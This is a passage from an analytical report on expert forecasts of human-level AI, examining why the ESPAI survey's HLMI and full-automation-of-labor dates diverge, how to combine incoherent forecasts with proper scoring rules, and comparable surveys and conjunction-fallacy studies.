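Respondents' answers about their own fields also suggest that they had limited, well-defined work in mind when they dated HLMI. AI Impacts asked them how far their area of AI had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues then projected each area forward, ignoring any acceleration. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. HLMI should take much longer than a typical research area if it includes the very last task, so a difference of only five years suggests that many respondents were thinking of the kind of performance they measure in their own work.

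Still, the economics supports a weaker claim than this explanation requires, because the bottleneck in a bundle of tasks is itself a task. O\*NET's lists for managers include directing and coordinating other people's work, and choosing what to study, the last tenth of the scientist's work, is also something she does for her employer. A job may well survive machines that can do *most* of its tasks, but HLMI requires machines that can do *every* task, including the bottlenecks. So the gap makes sense only if respondents used "task" in the everyday sense, for a short piece of work with clear instructions and a clear end.

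The explanation also doesn't account for why the remaining work should take another 56 years to automate, or 69 in the 2023 round. Machines would have to remain unable to do that work for decades while outperforming people at everything else, including research on building better machines.

### Adoption in place of feasibility

Respondents may have overlooked the instruction to think of feasibility and given the year when they expected people to actually stop working. The names of the milestones make this mistake easy, because "intelligence" is an ability but "full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a professional review, makes the same mistake.

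Adoption lags behind ability. InfoCom's *Ένας στους πέντε εργαζόμενους αναφέρει αντικατάσταση εργασιών από την AI* (2026), a Greek press account, describes a March 2026 poll of 2,000 American adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos. Half had used AI in the previous week, but about 62% of users gave it no more than one or two quick tasks even on the day they used it most. One in five workers said AI had taken over some of their tasks. Laws, contracts and habits may well keep people in some jobs long after machines can do them better.

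But just before the FAOL question, the same respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers and retail salespeople would be automatable, under the same instruction. If they were thinking of adoption, they gave even odds that trucking companies and shops would have replaced these workers by about the mid-2030s. Few people who expect slow adoption would say that. Respondents would therefore have to have misread only the final question, which is possible because the questions about single jobs use the word "automatable" and the final one uses "automation".

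The changes between survey rounds are a bigger problem for the adoption reading. If legal obstacles and habits caused the gap, it should have stayed about the same number of years while the date for HLMI moved, because a new model doesn't remove them. Instead it fell from 104 years in the summer of 2022 to 69 in October 2023. Sampling error is unlikely to have caused the drop. Grace and colleagues tested the change in the FAOL forecast among respondents who had to name years and found it significant (p = 0.0052). The adoption reading therefore requires that researchers cut the time they expected society to need by a third in little more than a year. Some may have reasoned that better AI would speed up its own adoption, but they would need to have shortened the adoption time by almost the same proportion as the time to HLMI.

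Competition also makes a lag of this length doubtful. The machines are by definition better and cheaper than people, so an employer that keeps human workers pays more for worse work. A few protected professions could last a long time this way, but it is hard to believe that a typical firm would keep paying more for 69 years.

### Undisrupted science

Only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption. Respondents who thought a war, a pandemic or a ban on AI research was likely could therefore give FAOL a lower probability even if they took both questions to describe the same event.

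To see how much disruption this would take, suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Let H(t) be the chance that it would arrive by year t if nothing interfered, and F(t) the chance that it really does. The share of arrivals that disruption has to block is then

b(t) = 1 − F(t)/H(t)

The 2023 curves give these values:

| Year | HLMI, assuming no disruption | FAOL | Share blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
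| 2037 | 31% | 10% | 68% |
| 2051 | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| 2116 | Just over 80% | 50% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the survey's results and is not a finding of AI Impacts. Adamczewski gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 as the years in which the HLMI curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, and the entries for 2037 and 2051 are linear interpolations between those points. His table gives 2110 as the year FAOL reaches 50%, but his text gives 2116, as do Grace and colleagues. With 2110, the last share would still be about 38%.

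The share falls over time, but it should rise if a permanent disruption could strike in any year. There are many more years in which disruption could prevent a milestone due in 2100 than one due in 2040, so it should block a larger proportion of late arrivals than of early ones.

One could reply that rapid progress in AI might cause a catastrophe, or frighten governments into stopping research, while slow progress would be safe. Disruption would then have to stop three fifths of the arrivals due by 2051 and practically none of those due in the following 65 years. Between 2051 and 2116, the HLMI curve rises by about 28 points and the FAOL curve by 30. If disruption only prevents arrivals, the FAOL rise can't be larger than the HLMI rise. The two-point excess is small enough to be sampling error, but it leaves no room for disruption to block any of the arrivals due after 2051.

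A temporary disruption fits the pattern better, because it delays arrivals from before 2051 until after. For this to explain the forecasts, respondents would have to expect setbacks lasting decades in most of the futures where AI progresses quickly, and the Covid-19 pandemic caused no such setback in AI research.

The same difficulty appears in the raw answers, without any fitted curves. Among people asked for probabilities, the mean for the next 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. For the next 20 years, the means were 34.7% and 12.3%. To explain these gaps, disruption to science would have to prevent 67% of the cases in which machines would otherwise outperform people at everything by 2033, and 65% of the cases over 20 years.

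Nothing else in the survey suggests such pessimism. The questions about single jobs didn't assume undisrupted science either, yet respondents gave a median probability of 90% that machines would be able to do the job of retail salesperson by 2073. That leaves at most 10% for a permanent disruption before machines can do that job.

A modest risk of disruption could still explain part of the gap. If disruption blocked 10% of arrivals at every date, the chance of the event would reach 50% when the HLMI curve reaches about 56%, at most twelve years after 2047. That would leave at least 57 years of the gap unexplained.

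### Machines in charge

The list of all occupations includes chief executives, judges, generals and ministers. If machines can do those jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps a human at the top will decide more slowly than its rivals, and may have to follow them or go out of business. Anyone who accepts FAOL therefore comes close to accepting that machines will be in charge. A researcher who thinks of AI as a tool under human control may resist that conclusion and forecast a date in the next century, or answer "never". A question about "every task" doesn't bring ministers to mind in the same way.

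The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 split between people near zero and people near certainty. That split fits this idea, especially since Adamczewski finds no such sharp division for HLMI. It would arise if some people rejected the whole idea of FAOL, or if some took the question to be about feasibility and others about adoption.

Management came only fourth among the categories of jobs that respondents named as the last to become automatable, with a little over half as many answers as computing and mathematics. If power were the obstacle, respondents should have named powerful jobs more often.

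These researchers also don't seem reluctant to consider extreme outcomes. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round they gave an average probability of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Someone who gives that a one-in-ten chance can presumably also imagine a machine as chief executive. Some people may still be reluctant to do so, but we can't tell from the survey how many, and it would take a large number to move an average by thirty points.

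### One job after every task

In 2023, respondents dated both surgeon and AI researcher after 2050, although another group put HLMI at 2047. The late date for AI researcher is the hardest to explain in these ways. The job involves little physical work. If respondents had been thinking of adoption, or of a collapse of science, they should have given late dates for truck driver and salesperson too. A machine that can do AI research may be alarming, but that would not explain the late date for surgeon, since surgeons hold no power over society.

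A narrow reading of "every task" explains the forecasts for both jobs. If respondents thought of short, well-defined pieces of work, they could expect machines to outperform people at all of them by 2047 and still doubt that a machine could run a research project or take responsibility for a patient. Their forecasts would then be in a logical order, as the defence claims.

This view reconciles the two forecasts, but it implies that the HLMI date is too early. The definition of HLMI covers every task that human workers do, including deciding what to research next. Respondents who left such work out were dating a less demanding milestone. HLMI as defined would come later than 2047, or later than 2042 in the latest round, and the survey doesn't show how much later.

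This matters most when people quote the HLMI date as a forecast of artificial general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does this when it compares the 2047 date with prediction markets and computing-based models that point to the 2030s. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what AGI must be able to do. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, a "Competent" AGI only has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Machines that do every well-defined task better and more cheaply than people would very probably have passed that level already, so the HLMI date is too late as a forecast of Competent AGI.

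If AGI means a system that could take over a researcher's job, the HLMI date is too early, according to the respondents' own answers. The FAOL date is also unsuitable, because it depends on when the last occupation can be automated, and some respondents may have included guesses about adoption. ESPAI includes a direct question about the job of AI researcher, and the 2023 forecast for it was later than 2050.

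## The view that the two answers should be combined

ESPAI asks two questions about when human-level AI will arrive, HLMI and FAOL, and their answers are decades apart. Rather than choose between them, Adamczewski merges the answers from the 2023 round into a single curve, which reaches 50% in 2073.

He argues that HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question. He also expects a single headline figure to spread regardless of what AI Impacts does, and he thinks publishing two dates without a combined one makes it easier for people to pick the date that suits what they already believe.

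### Which date people quote

Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles citing the preprint on the 2023 round that appeared on the first two pages of Google Scholar's results. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Of the other 13, eleven used no numbers from the survey, one quoted forecasts for two single tasks, and one quoted only the risk of extinction.

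Seven articles is a small sample, but all six that gave a single date used the one for HLMI. If each had chosen by coin toss, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would be 1 in 64.

The count doesn't show why they picked it. Three of the six are about catastrophic or existential risk from AI, a subject for which an early date is convenient. But HLMI may simply have seemed closer to what they meant by human-level AI. HLMI also comes first in the abstract by Grace and colleagues, though the FAOL date is in the next sentence, so anyone who read that far had seen both. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* likewise covers both milestones in the text but only HLMI in the title.

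Printing the two dates side by side evidently doesn't make people repeat both. Adamczewski seems to be right about readers, though he may be wrong about the questions.

### From two sets of answers to one curve

Adamczewski draws a curve exactly through each respondent's three points, then pools the curves. He can't pool the raw answers because the fixed-years questions covered different years for the two milestones.

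The HLMI group is larger, so a simple pool would give it 69% of the weight. He balances the groups by resampling, which means drawing repeatedly from the FAOL answers so that each counts, on average, about 2.2 times as much as an HLMI answer. This adds no information, since the FAOL forecasts still come from 774 people. For each year, he then takes the median of all the probabilities in the pool.

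The table compares his result with the published curves, and with what the published method would give if it averaged the two curves equally. The third row is a calculation by straight-line interpolation between the published points, so it is only approximate:

| Curve for the 2023 round | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
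| Both, equal weight, mean | About 2037 | About 2081 | After 2110 |
| Both, equal weight, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 80% date is earlier than the 80% date on either published curve. Averaging the two curves can't cause this, because the average always lies between them. The early date comes from the switch from means to medians, which start lower and end higher. The switch barely changes the 50% date, but it delays the 20% date by about eleven years and brings the 80% date forward by an unknown and possibly very large amount.

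Adamczewski rates his confidence that each of his changes is an improvement. He has "moderate" confidence in combining HLMI and FAOL, and "very low" confidence, his lowest rating, in using the median. He chose the median only because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. Yet he also urges people to quote the 20% and 80% dates instead of the 50% date, and those two dates depend most on the use of the median.

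He has "very high" confidence in showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of the pooled forecasts runs from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

Adamczewski also argues that anyone who keeps the HLMI and FAOL answers apart because they depend on wording should separate the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers too, which would produce four curves. AI Impacts already pools the latter two, although their wordings also lead to very different dates. His argument works against people who think HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but it is weaker against those who don't, because the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings share a definition, while HLMI and FAOL are defined differently.

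### Repairing a forecast that breaks the order

The general theory for handling probabilities that contradict one another is to replace them with the nearest consistent set. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove a theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that explains why this is worth doing.

They measure a forecast by its penalty. Under the best-known rule, a forecast of probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and the penalties for several events add up. This rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 60%, and 0.2425 if she says 65%.

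By the theorem, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty, whatever happens. No alternative to a coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every outcome. This holds under every proper rule that adds up penalties in this way, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends it to rules that don't simply add them up.

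Suppose that A entails B, and that a forecaster gives A a 30% chance by 2050 and B only 22%. The repair moves both to 26%:

| By 2050 | Penalty for 30% and 22% | Penalty for 26% and 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both arrive | 1.0984 | 1.0952 |
| Only B arrives | 0.6984 | 0.6152 |
| Neither arrives | 0.1384 | 0.1352 |

The repaired forecast has a lower penalty in every row, though in two of them the difference is only 0.0032. The table has no row for A arriving alone, because A entails B. If A could arrive alone, the original forecast would have the lower penalty in that case, 0.5384 against 0.6152.

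A graph with the probability of A on one axis and the probability of B on the other shows why the repair works. The three possible outcomes are points on the graph, and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The pair of 30% and 22% lies just outside the triangle, next to the side where the two probabilities are equal. Moving the pair to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. Under the squared rule, the penalty is the squared distance to the corner for the outcome that occurs, so the move lowers the penalty in every case.

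To find the nearest point, one looks for the probabilities x for A and y for B that minimize

(x − 0.30)² + (y − 0.22)², with x no larger than y

The best solution makes x and y equal, and the number closest to both 0.30 and 0.22 in this sense is their mean, 0.26. For any pair in the wrong order, the best solution likewise replaces both numbers with their mean.

If HLMI entails FAOL, the published curves are in the wrong order at every probability in the table above. Repairing them year by year replaces both curves with their average, which is the third row of that table. Averaging the two curves with equal weight is thus a repair in the theorem's sense, and it puts both milestones at even odds in about 2081. (The true date is probably a few years earlier, since both curves are likely to flatten over time and straight lines ignore that.)

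Adamczewski's median is a similar approach, since the median of a set of numbers minimizes the total absolute distance to them, as the mean minimizes the total squared distance. But the median isn't guaranteed to lower the penalty in every outcome. In 2048 the published curves give about 50% for HLMI and 18% for FAOL. A single probability for both milestones has a lower penalty in every outcome only if it lies between about 32% and 38%, and Adamczewski's pooled curve is at 20%. His forecast will have a higher penalty than the contradictory pair if both milestones have arrived by 2048 (1.28 compared with 0.92), and a lower one in the other two outcomes.

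The combined answer also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the squared rule, and under it the nearest coherent pair comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds. This gives 32% for 2048, whereas the squared rule gives 34%. Adamczewski considered averaging odds in a similar way across all the individual forecasts, but many respondents gave probabilities of exactly zero or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result.

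### What the repair leaves open

The nearest coherent forecast is only one of many that beat the original, so the theorem does not prove that HLMI and FAOL should share a date. For 2048, giving HLMI 20% and FAOL 49% also has a lower penalty than 50% and 18% in every outcome, and it keeps the milestones far apart, with FAOL first. In an example by Predd and colleagues, the incoherent forecast gives 95% to an event and 55% to another that the first entails, and the coherent forecast that beats it gives 60% and 90%. Merging the two numbers makes the smallest possible change to what people said, which is a reasonable principle for a summary, but the theorem does not show that the smallest change is the most accurate one.

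If the respondents took an occupation to be more than its tasks, their answers may not need repair. Machines could then reach HLMI by 2048 without reaching FAOL. If that happened, the original pair of probabilities would have a penalty of 0.28, and moving both to 34% would nearly double it, to 0.55.

The combined date is then not a forecast of either milestone. Adamczewski suggests describing it as when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations", but the "or" obscures this problem. Taken literally, it means whichever comes first, and that date can't be later than the HLMI date. The pool also mixes forecasts that assume undisrupted science with forecasts that don't, so it isn't clear whether a reader of the combined date should make that assumption.

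Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate. If researchers expect AI progress in general to be far slower or faster than it turns out to be, averaging their answers won't remove the error. Whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate is a separate, empirical question. The guarantee also covers only the total penalty for both milestones. A government that cares only about HLMI would see its forecast for 2048 fall from 50% to 34%, and if HLMI does arrive by then, the averaging will have made that forecast worse.

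Finally, someone has to choose the weights. With weight w on HLMI, the repaired probability is w times the HLMI probability plus 1 − w times the FAOL probability. The date moves a long way as w changes, again using straight-line interpolation:

| Weight on HLMI | Even odds |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2047 |
| 75% | About 2064 |
| 69%, one vote per answer | About 2068 |
| 50% | About 2081 |
| 25% | About 2098 |
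| 0% | 2116 |

Equal weighting counts each FAOL respondent more than twice as much as each HLMI respondent. One argument for giving HLMI more weight is that its date is more precise. The FAOL group may have given more considered answers after thinking about specific jobs, which would favor FAOL, but someone who thinks this lead-up biased the group would put the weight on HLMI. Choosing the weights therefore reopens the dispute over what caused the gap, which the combined date was supposed to let readers avoid.

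### One date, two dates or a range

Grace and colleagues report both dates without combining them, which fits the purpose of the survey. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it asks similar questions in several ways to check whether answers depend on choices that seem unimportant, and that it highlights this sensitivity in its reports. A reader who sees only 2073 can't know that one version of the question gave 2047 and another gave 2116. In the same *FAQ*, Grace says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and respond with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. The 69-year gap between the two dates shows how rough the estimates are.

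Giving two dates also lets readers choose the one that fits their question, as long as they know what it covers. The drawback is that people citing the forecast may leave out the second date, as almost all of those in Adamczewski's citation count did.

The two answers are harder to separate when they are reported as a range. AI Impacts used a range in its summary of the 2023 results, which said that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by "1-5 decades" since 2022. The HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The same approach would put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2047 and 2116, depending on the question.

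The range from 2047 to 2116 resembles Adamczewski's own range only by coincidence. In his shortest suggested summary, experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Those years are the 20% and 80% dates on one pooled curve, so they describe uncertainty about when a single event will happen. The range from 2047 to 2116 runs between the 50% dates for the two questions, and each question's own uncertainty extends well beyond it.

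The range between the two 50% dates is probably the safest choice for a reader with room for only one line. It doesn't require the two questions to mean the same thing, and it needs no weights. But someone who has to put a single curve into a model can't use a range. For them, a pooled curve is more defensible than using HLMI without saying so, provided they also run the two curves separately. Adamczewski himself wants the separate results to remain available. Nobody seems to have tested whether a combined headline would stop people from quoting HLMI anyway.

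AI Impacts published Adamczewski's analysis, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* credits the analysis with several improvements. Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. But Portfolio's article on the fourth round doesn't give the combined date. It leads with the HLMI date and traces it through all four rounds before mentioning the much later date for all occupations. A newspaper may leave out a figure that a report contains, so this is weak evidence about how AI Impacts presents the result. Still, the HLMI date again got most of the attention.

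## Whether people reverse the order when they see both milestones

Suppose a researcher saw the HLMI and FAOL questions together. If the gap between ESPAI's two groups came only from the wording and the lead-up, she should notice that the questions are effectively the same and give similar dates. If she thinks they describe different events, she should keep her dates decades apart and be able to explain why.

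ESPAI can't show whether people would reverse the order if they saw both milestones, because nobody answered both questions in 2023. The December 2024 round appears to have kept the questions split between respondents. The two rounds are very similar, and if the same people had dated both milestones, AI Impacts could say more about the cause of the gap than it does.

The survey contains one nested set of questions, which asks about five single occupations and then all occupations. People can still reverse the order when both are in one block. In 2016, Asian respondents on average gave a later date for automating AI researchers than for automating all jobs. AI Impacts has released the anonymized answers from 2023, so an analyst could count how many people dated full automation of labor earlier than one of their own five occupations. The count would show how many contradictions come from haste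 alone, whatever people mean by "task".

### A scenario that seemed likelier than one of its parts

Psychologists have studied this kind of reversal since the 1980s as the conjunction fallacy. "A and B" entails B, so it can't be more probable than B. This is the simplest form of the ordering constraint. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people respect it.

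Some of their participants were professionals. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them analysts who made forecasts for a living. Separate groups estimated the probability of an event in 1983 and of the same event with a cause attached:

| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations completely | 0.47% |
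| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The estimates are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers. In both pairs, the group asked about the more demanding event gave the higher probability. Someone asked only about a diplomatic break may not think of a cause, and the invasion supplies one.

Expressed in odds, the first difference is a factor of 3.4. The mean ESPAI answers for the next 20 years, 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, differ by a factor of 3.8. Professional forecasters in separate groups can thus produce a reversal of about the same proportions. But at such low probabilities the factor of 3.4 amounts to a third of a percentage point, and the extra detail also worked differently. In Istanbul it made the more demanding event easier to imagine. In ESPAI the detail came before FAOL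 and consisted mostly of obstacles. (Support theory allows for both effects.)

### When people saw both items

The Istanbul forecasters never compared the two versions, but participants in other experiments did. In the best-known one, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They then saw two statements side by side, that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second as more probable.

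Doctors did no better. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank her possible symptoms by probability. One item on the list was partial paralysis, which is rare in such cases. Another was partial paralysis with breathlessness, a common symptom. Across the cases, 91% of the rankings put the combination above the rare symptom alone.

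Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors what they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean, and 60 said that it was among the patient's symptoms. If they had taken it to mean paralysis and nothing else, the combination could well have been more probable, and one might have defended them in the same way as the ESPAI respondents. Another 24 doctors discussed their answers as a group after learning of the mistake. They were surprised and dismayed, and didn't defend their answers.

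These experiments add a third possible result to the two at the start of this section. People can see both items, keep them in the wrong order, and be unable to justify it. A gap that remained after researchers compared HLMI and FAOL side by side would therefore show that they have two events in mind only if they could also explain the gap.

### Formats that shrink the error

The error is much less common under some conditions. Only 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it on a version of the Linda problem with just the two statements. Asking for counts instead of percentages also reduces it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged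 to each group, 25% did.

Klaus Fiedler (1988), in *The Dependence of the Conjunction Fallacy on Subtle Linguistic Factors*, found that the error rate fell from 91% to 22% when he changed the Linda problem in this way. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, think the word "probable" causes much of the error, because many people take it to mean something like "plausible" or "believable". If so, the students who picked the feminist bank teller were answering a different question and may have answered it sensibly. Barbara Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) later ran joint experiments, described in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, and still found the error in some of the versions that used counts.

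AI researchers have more mathematical training than most of these participants, and ESPAI has no misleading character sketch. Most researchers would probably correct the order if they accepted that one milestone entails the other. Asking for counts could make the link easier to see: out of 100 ways the next 25 years might go, in how many can machines do every task, and in how many could someone build a machine for every occupation?

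### Researchers who dated nested shares of tasks

In one survey, AI researchers each forecast several nested milestones. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University surveyed people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 completed responses. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. They asked about 90% and 99% twice, once for all AI systems together and once for a single broadly capable system.

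A single system that can do 90% of tasks guarantees that all systems together can, and 99% guarantees 90%. The waits, in years, were:

| Milestone | Median wait for a 50% chance | Mean wait for a 50% chance | Mean wait for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of tasks, all systems together | 10 | 22 | 75 |
| 90% of tasks, all systems together | 25 | 65 | 184 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 32.5 | 61 | 146 |
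| 99% of tasks, all systems together | 50 | 78 | 175 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 50 | 106 | 219 |

The medians, including those for 10% and 90% chances, satisfy every constraint, but the means don't. On average, respondents put a 90% chance of AI doing 90% of tasks 184 years away, but a 90% chance of it doing 99% of tasks only 175 years away.

This reversal probably comes from how the means were calculated rather than from anyone's mistake. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues treated waits of more than 5,000 years as "never" and left them out of the means. Fifteen people answered "never" for 99% of tasks, but only six did so for 90% of tasks by all systems together. The other nine were therefore counted in the mean for 90% but not in the mean for 99%. If their waits for 90% averaged about 340 years, they could have caused the whole reversal with coherent answers. The reversal between all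 systems together and one system is larger. For 90% of tasks, the mean wait was 184 years for all systems together and 146 years for one system. Eight people answered "never" for one system, two more than for all systems together, and those two could have caused this reversal if they put the milestone for all systems about 3,000 years away.

The team also discarded some answers as inconsistent, including forecasts in the wrong order, which could make the results look more consistent than they were. But only seven people had answers removed for these or similar reasons, such as blank entries, which is too few to move the medians much.

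So researchers do keep nested milestones in order, at least in the middle of the sample, when they can see that one contains the other. But this survey made the order easy to see. The milestones differed by a number, and the survey presented them in ascending order, from 50% to 99%, so respondents could order them without thinking about what a task is. The survey's definitions also treated jobs as made up of tasks, and it had no question about all occupations. It is good evidence that researchers can apply the ordering constraint, but weak evidence about whether they would apply it to HLMI and FAOL.

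The order was still reversed between surveys. A median wait of 50 years from 2018 puts 99% of tasks in 2068, seven years after the 2016 ESPAI date for all tasks. Respondents who had just dated 50% and 90% may have felt that 99% needed much more time, whereas ESPAI respondents had no lower percentages to compare with. But the seven-year gap is small enough that differences between the samples could explain it.

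### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

In each wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same experts several questions about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

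The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading speaks of "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to mistake for an even chance by that year. To remove the assumption, one multiplies by 80%:

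| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, in about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, so the panel's real median may differ somewhat.)

Three other questions in the wave bear on the order. METR, a research organization, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI models fail at it too often. The median expert gave even odds that a model would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. AGI as LEAP defines it would very probably have passed that level, so the level should come no later than AGI. The forecasts keep that order, but the 27 years between 2030 and the 2057 date for AGI made it hard to get wrong.

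Experts also expected the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which again fits a date of 2030 for eight hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so they expected it to more than double in about eight months and then take three or four years to more than double again. That sudden slowdown is odd, but it doesn't violate any rule of probability.

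Finally, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that compares it with past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach one of the top two levels, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. That is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but the forecasts are compatible because AI could transform the world without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

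The order looks worse when LEAP is compared with ESPAI. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work, allows machines to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and may cost five times as much as a person. HLMI makes none of these exceptions, so it should come later, yet ESPAI's date for it is 2042. The two surveys had different respondents and also asked different kinds of questions. LEAP asks what panelists will agree on, and a majority could take years to accept that AGI exists, or accept it too early. ESPAI asks about the capability itself and, for HLMI, tells respondents to assume that nothing disrupts science.

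### An odd pair of answers that breaks no rule

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 10,980 American adults with one of 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which published the study. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of the workers among them expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then.

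Neither milestone entails the other, so a forecast can coherently put them in either order, even though it seems strange to expect a Nobel Prize before ordinary office work. A system could find a new class of antibiotics without being able to change a dressing or calm an angry customer, and a machine could do most of a bus driver's work without discovering anything.

The two percentages are also shares of respondents, not probabilities, and they come from different groups. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that half of the adults answered for 2027 and half for 2030. The analysis left out people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% depending on the question. The discovery was one of eight tasks. For each task, respondents judged whether AI could do it as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether anyone would use it.

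Shares of people can reveal a violation only when one answer guarantees the other. The Nobel-level discovery is one of the eight tasks, so the share of people expecting AI to do all eight can't exceed the share expecting the discovery. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that 96% of the employees expected AI to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, and 91% expected the discovery. These shares are consistent if about 5% expected every task except the discovery.

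The employees' answers resemble the pattern in ESPAI. Nine in ten expected the discovery by 2030, but only a little over half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work. So people who answered both questions still expected AI to produce a single brilliant result before it could do most of a job. This gives the different-events account some support, but the two milestones have no logical link, so the employees had no contradiction to notice or explain.

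### Asking the same researchers both questions

To find out what ESPAI's respondents mean, AI Impacts could divide them at random into four groups:

| Group | What they date |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | HLMI only |
| 2 | FAOL only |
| 3 | Both, on one page, in random order |
| 4 | Both, after reading that working in an occupation counts as a task |

All four groups would read the same assumption about undisrupted science and choose from the same years, and none would date single jobs first. If the gap between groups 1 and 2 nearly disappeared, the lead-up or the missing assumption must have caused most of the original gap.

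If a gap remained, group 3 would show whether people keep it when they see both questions. If framing causes the gap, most people in that group should give the same date, or nearly the same date, for both. If people have different events in mind, the gap should persist in group 3 but disappear in group 4, where the instructions rule out the narrow reading of "task". A gap that persisted in group 4 too would be a clear ordering violation, like the doctors' rankings.

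The groups wouldn't have to be large. With 350 people in each, 1,400 in all, the standard error of the difference between group 3's gap and the gap between groups 1 and 2 would be at most about 6.5 percentage points. In 2023 the mean answers for the next 20 years were about 22 points apart, more than three times that error. The latest round had 1,580 participants, enough for four groups of that size.

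Putting the questions side by side could influence the answers. Some respondents would assume the questions must differ and invent a difference, while others would match their dates to look consistent. AI Impacts should therefore follow the dates with a direct question, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the doctors, and ask whether machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people while there was still an occupation that no machine could be built to do. A respondent who dates FAOL later has defended the gap if she says yes and names such an occupation, but has contradicted herself if she says no.

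Respondents who date HLMI before FAOL should get the chance to change either date after seeing both milestones. If most of them move HLMI later, their early date came from overlooking the hardest tasks. If most move FAOL earlier, the word "occupation" had made them too cautious.

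## Linked AGI questions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets

If ordering violations come mostly from haste, or from not seeing the related question, they should be rarer on Metaculus and in prediction markets than in ESPAI. Metaculus scores its forecasters and lists related questions next to one another with their current medians, and traders in prediction markets lose money when they are wrong.

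### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Most AGI dates that people quote from Metaculus come from two questions with similar titles. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers the earlier milestone, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) covers the later one. The titles suggest that reaching the later milestone entails reaching the earlier one.

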